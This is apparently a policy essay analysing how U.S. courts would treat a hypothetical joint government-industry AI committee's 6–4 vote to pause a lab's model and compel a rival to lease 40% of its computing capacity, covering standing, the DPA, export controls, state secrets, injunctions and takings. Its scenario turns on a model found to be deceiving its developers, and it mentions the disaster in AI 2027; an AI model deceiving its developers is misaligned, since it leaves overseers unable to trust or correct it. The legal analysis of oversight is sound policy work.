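Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Bills from the current Congress expire then, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings and usually control subpoenas. Before the election, Representative Ted Lieu proposed to his party's leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. Such a committee would be well placed to investigate a joint body, especially if members of both parties signed its requests.

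Passing a law will still be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican support, and Trump can veto whatever passes. He might accept a modest law, since the accord he signed with the labs acknowledges that its promises may eventually belong in legislation. He is less likely to sign one that lets Congress or a commission overrule him.

Supporters of a limit on joint bodies would do best to attach it to a bill the president can't easily veto. The annual defense act is the obvious choice, and Congress has already used it to ban the Chinese AI model DeepSeek from government systems. Trump vetoed the defense act for fiscal 2021, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects social media companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode the veto by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. That was the only override of his first term, and it depended on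 many Republicans voting against him.

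## One committee vote, challenged under each legal basis

A company that loses a vote in the joint body can sue the next day, while Congress could take months to act against the body. The company's chances of winning depend heavily on which legal power officials use to enforce the vote.

Suppose a joint body has six officials and four executives, one of whom runs the lab whose newest model is in question. The members see evidence that the model is deceiving its developers. They vote 6–4 that the lab must stop using the model, even internally, and that a rival with no seat on the body must lease 40% of its computing capacity to the lab so that the lab can build a safer replacement. The officials split 3–3, so the executives decide the result. The three from other companies vote yes, and the lab's own executive votes no.

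### Who has standing to sue

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. The lab would lose its best model and the rival much of its computing capacity, so both would easily have standing.

Customers might qualify too. Legion LegalTech relied on its "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 when it sued over Lutnick's export-control letter, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). No judge decided whether that was enough.

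People who want a model stopped have much less access to the courts. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't sue, because the injury they feared wasn't "certainly impending". If the joint body had voted 6–4 to keep using the model, someone who sued over a feared catastrophe would probably have lost for the same reason. A decision to continue, which leads to disaster in *AI 2027*, is therefore much harder to challenge in court than a decision to stop.

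### An order under the DPA

If the commerce secretary turned both parts of the vote into DPA orders, both companies would have to obey unless a court intervened. They could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets judges set aside an agency's final decision if it is unlawful or poorly reasoned. The DPA exempts its regulations from the APA's rules on procedure, but the exemption in the U.S. Code doesn't mention the APA's sections on judicial review. An industry-wide regulation, issued instead of the two orders, would normally need 30 days of public comment, though a temporary one could take effect sooner in urgent circumstances.

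The lab would argue that Title I doesn't cover a pause, and would have a good chance of winning. The rival would have a harder case, because allocating scarce capacity is closer to what Title I is for. It would challenge the secretary's findings and the connection between the lab's replacement model and national defense. Both could also argue that the secretary had simply copied a decision made by their competitors.

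The president could avoid APA review by signing the orders himself. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts sued after it lost a seat in the House of Representatives because of how the government counted military personnel overseas. The Supreme Court held that the state couldn't challenge the count under the APA, because the commerce secretary's census report wasn't final until the president acted on it, and the president isn't an "agency".

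The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), which is even closer to the example. A commission had voted on which military bases to close, and the president had approved its list. The challengers couldn't get either decision reviewed. A joint body that voted and then sent its recommendation to the president could have the same protection. *Constraining the Statutory President* (Kovacs, 2020) points out that the president also doesn't have to meet the APA's requirements to consult the public and explain a decision, even when his power comes entirely from a statute.

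The companies could still sue the officials who carried out the president's orders, as the steel companies sued Sawyer. They could also raise constitutional claims, such as that the executives who voted were biased.

### An executive order without a statute

An executive order that cited no statute would not bind either company. If officials tried to enforce it, a judge would probably stop them under *Youngstown*.

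A president would do better to cite a statute, even a weak one. In *Dalton*, the Court said that exceeding statutory authority doesn't automatically violate the Constitution, and noted that Truman's lawyers had claimed no statutory authority for the steel seizure. A company that couldn't use the APA would then need *ultra vires* review, in which a judge decides whether an official exceeded their legal authority.

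This kind of review is very narrow. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), Texas and a landowner argued that the commission had no power to license a private site for nuclear waste. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument as an *ultra vires* claim. It said such claims succeed only when an agency acts entirely outside its powers and "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute. In *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025), legal experts say the ruling might make it harder to challenge illegal executive action when no statute provides for a lawsuit. Still, the importers who defeated Trump's tariffs won on the meaning of a statute, though they could sue in a specialized trade court.

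### An export-control letter

A letter from the commerce secretary would bind the lab only where foreigners were involved, so American employees could keep using the model. The letter couldn't force the rival to lease anything, although officials might threaten the rival's own exports to get its agreement.

An export-control letter would be harder for the lab to challenge than a DPA order, because the U.S. Code exempts decisions made under the export statute from the APA's judicial review sections as well as its procedural rules. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx challenged a policy that made it liable for helping customers break export rules even if it didn't know they were doing so. The D.C. Circuit ruled against FedEx, partly because an ordinary mistake by the department in interpreting the statute wouldn't have been enough to overturn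 the policy.

Later that month, the same court decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). The Commerce Department had put a Chinese spinning mill on an export restriction list over forced labor, which the mill denied using. The mill argued that the list was meant for threats such as terrorism and weapons. The judges refused to block the restriction because nothing in the statute clearly prohibited it, and they gave the government extra deference on foreign policy and national security. They also doubted that an agency's violation of its own regulations could support an *ultra vires* claim.

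These rulings weaken the lab's best argument, that answering a prompt isn't an export. Much of the support for that argument comes from Commerce's own regulations and past opinions, not from a clear prohibition in the statute. The lab would do better with a constitutional claim if it had evidence that officials were punishing it for its speech.

Because Commerce sends these letters privately, customers may not know enough to challenge one.

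### Agreements, contracts and shares

A voluntary agreement under section 708 would be a weak way to enforce this vote. If the lab had joined, it could leave or refuse to stop using the model, though it would lose its antitrust protection. The rival would have no obligations unless it had joined and agreed to a plan for sharing computing capacity. Even if everyone complied, customers or state governments might bring an antitrust case, arguing that the executives had made the decision and the official in charge had merely approved it.

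A Pentagon contract with a committee clause could bind the lab if the clause covered this model. It would not bind the rival, which never signed it. If the lab ignored the vote, the Pentagon could end the contract or sue for damages, but it would struggle to get a court to order the lab to stop. If the lab obeyed but thought the Pentagon had misused the clause, the lab would usually have to sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims.

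A golden share in the lab would give the government a stronger remedy, because Delaware's Court of Chancery can order a company to follow its charter. But a veto over new decisions might not cover a model the lab is already using, so the charter would have to let the government withdraw its consent later. The share would give the government no rights over the rival, and the lab's shareholders could challenge how the lab issued it.

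### A new statute

Congress could bind both companies with one law. The law could let a body suspend models and order leases at a fair price, and it could specify which court would hear appeals. But because executives from competing companies decided this vote, a court would probably overturn the result and require a new decision without them.

| Legal basis | Does it bind the lab? | Does it bind the rival? | Who could sue | Likely remedy |
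|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA order | Yes, unless a court blocks it | Yes, unless a court blocks it | Both companies, perhaps customers | Judge sets aside the pause; the lease may survive, with payment |
| Voluntary agreement | Only while it takes part | Only if it joined | Customers, states, the Justice Department | Loss of antitrust protection, damages |
| Executive order alone | No | No | Either company, if officials enforce it | Injunction against the officials |
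| Export-control letter | Partly, for foreign users and staff | No | The lab, perhaps customers | Probably a settlement; an injunction is hard to get |
| Contract | Yes, if the clause covers the model | No | The government or the lab | Money or an end to the contract |
| Golden share | Yes, if the charter covers current models | No | The government or the lab's shareholders | Order to follow the charter, or cancellation of the share |
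| New statute | Yes | Yes | Both companies | New decision without the executives' votes, and payment for the lease |

### Secret evidence

The government might use the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of the case. The leading decision is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows sued after their husbands died in the crash of an Air Force bomber testing secret electronic equipment, and they asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the government withhold it. Under *Reynolds*, the head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege, and the judge must then decide whether disclosure would pose a reasonable danger to national security. The Air Force eventually declassified the report, which described maintenance failures but gave no details of the secret equipment.

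In the example, the lab would have its own test results, so it could dispute much of the government's evidence about the model. It would have more trouble proving who made the decision. Its executive attended the meeting but couldn't share classified details with lawyers who lacked clearances, and the government might refuse to release the minutes. The rival would be worse off, because it has never tested the model and couldn't judge whether the lab needed a replacement. In some cases, a judge can also read the government's classified evidence privately, so the companies can't respond to it.

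Secrecy can also leave a contract dispute unresolved. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Navy had canceled a contract for a stealth aircraft. The contractors blamed their delays on the government's refusal to share secret technology, and the courts couldn't test that claim without exposing secrets. The Supreme Court left both sides where they were, so the government couldn't recover the roughly $1.35 billion it had already paid and the contractors couldn't collect any more.

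### What an injunction would cover

To get a preliminary injunction, which blocks an order while a case continues, a company must show that it will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that a court couldn't repair later. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. A judge who saw credible evidence that the model was deceiving its developers might leave the pause in place for a while, despite doubts about its legal basis. The lease is less urgent, so a judge would be more willing to block it.

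The injunction would normally protect only the companies that sued. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal judges probably can't block a policy for everyone in the country. According to the law firm Weil (2025), judges can still grant broad relief in a class action, or when a plaintiff can't get complete relief without it.

If only the lab sued and won, the rival would still have to lease out its computing capacity. The lab could then use both its dangerous model and the rival's chips. To avoid this, the rival would need to file its own case or join the lab's. There are too few frontier labs for an ordinary class action, but their customers could form a class.

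*CASA* didn't decide whether a judge can use the APA to set aside an agency's decision for everyone. That power would matter a lot for a regulation covering the whole industry, but not much for orders to two named companies. Challengers couldn't rely on it against export controls, because the export statute excludes that part of the APA.

### Compensation for computing capacity and trade secrets

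Even if the orders were lawful, the Constitution would require the government to pay just compensation for any property it took. The rival would have a much stronger claim than the lab.

During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners would move to more essential work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to compensate the owners because the government hadn't occupied or used the mines. The lab's claim for compensation over a paused model would face the same objection. The lab could argue that there is no war and that a long pause would destroy the model's value, but courts often accept heavy losses from safety regulation.

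*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) helps the rival much more. To support raisin prices, the government required growers to set aside part of their crop, 47% in one season. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them the value of the raisins plus a penalty. The Supreme Court held that demanding the raisins was a taking, just as demanding land would be, and that the Hornes didn't have to pay the fine. A compulsory lease of 40% of a company's computing capacity looks similar, since someone else would be using the company's property.

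The rent could satisfy the constitutional requirement if it matched the market price, which is fairly easy to find because companies rent AI chips every day. But compensation generally covers the value of what the government takes, not the profits the owner hoped to earn with it. So the rival would probably get nothing for falling behind in model development.

The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets are property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides, which the agency could use to assess competitors' products. The company could claim compensation for data it had submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it had submitted later, when it knew the agency could use or disclose them. A lab that showed the joint body its training methods under a promise of secrecy could therefore have a claim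 if officials passed them to a competitor, but probably not if it had joined knowing that this might happen.

The government might try to extend this reasoning to computing capacity by making companies agree to lease it in return for a license to release models. In *Horne*, the Court rejected a similar argument because selling raisins isn't a special government benefit. But it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides, and a frontier model seems more like a pesticide. Congress would still have to create the licensing system first.

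Under *Monsanto*, courts also can't block a lawful taking if the owner can claim compensation afterwards. So if the DPA authorizes the lease, the rival gets money. If it doesn't, the rival can seek an injunction, as the steel companies did. The rival can't pursue both remedies at once, because the Court of Federal Claims can't hear a claim while the plaintiff has a case based on substantially the same facts in another court. The rival would probably seek the injunction first, since it has six years to claim the money.

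### Court rulings in days and weeks

The steel case was unusually fast for a dispute that reached the Supreme Court.

| Date in 1952 | Days after the seizure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | 0 | Truman orders the seizure |
| April 9 | 1 | A trial judge refuses to block it immediately |
| April 29 | 21 | A second trial judge, David Pine, rules against Truman |
| April 30 | 22 | An appeals court suspends Pine's injunction |
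| May 3 | 25 | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case |
| May 12 | 34 | The Supreme Court hears arguments |
| June 2 | 55 | The Supreme Court rules against Truman |

The Supreme Court can go faster, as it did in 1971, when it decided the Pentagon Papers case 15 days after the government first sued. But most companies will have to rely on a trial judge for the first few weeks. Anthropic waited 17 days for its injunction in California, according to the dates in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported that Judge Lin then put the injunction on hold for seven days so that the government could appeal. Lutnick withdrew his export-control letter after 18 days, before any judge had ruled on it.

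The lab's best hope of a ruling within days is a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue within hours. It usually lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once. The judge would have to decide with little evidence and perhaps no technical expertise. The lab could lose its lead during the pause, but blocking the pause could let a dangerous model do irreversible damage. Many judges would probably leave the pause in place for those first days and ask for a fuller hearing.

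The rival has more time, because it would have to move its own customers and research off the chips before the lab could use them, and that might take weeks. If the rival sued immediately, a judge could probably rule on the lease before it had handed over much of its capacity.
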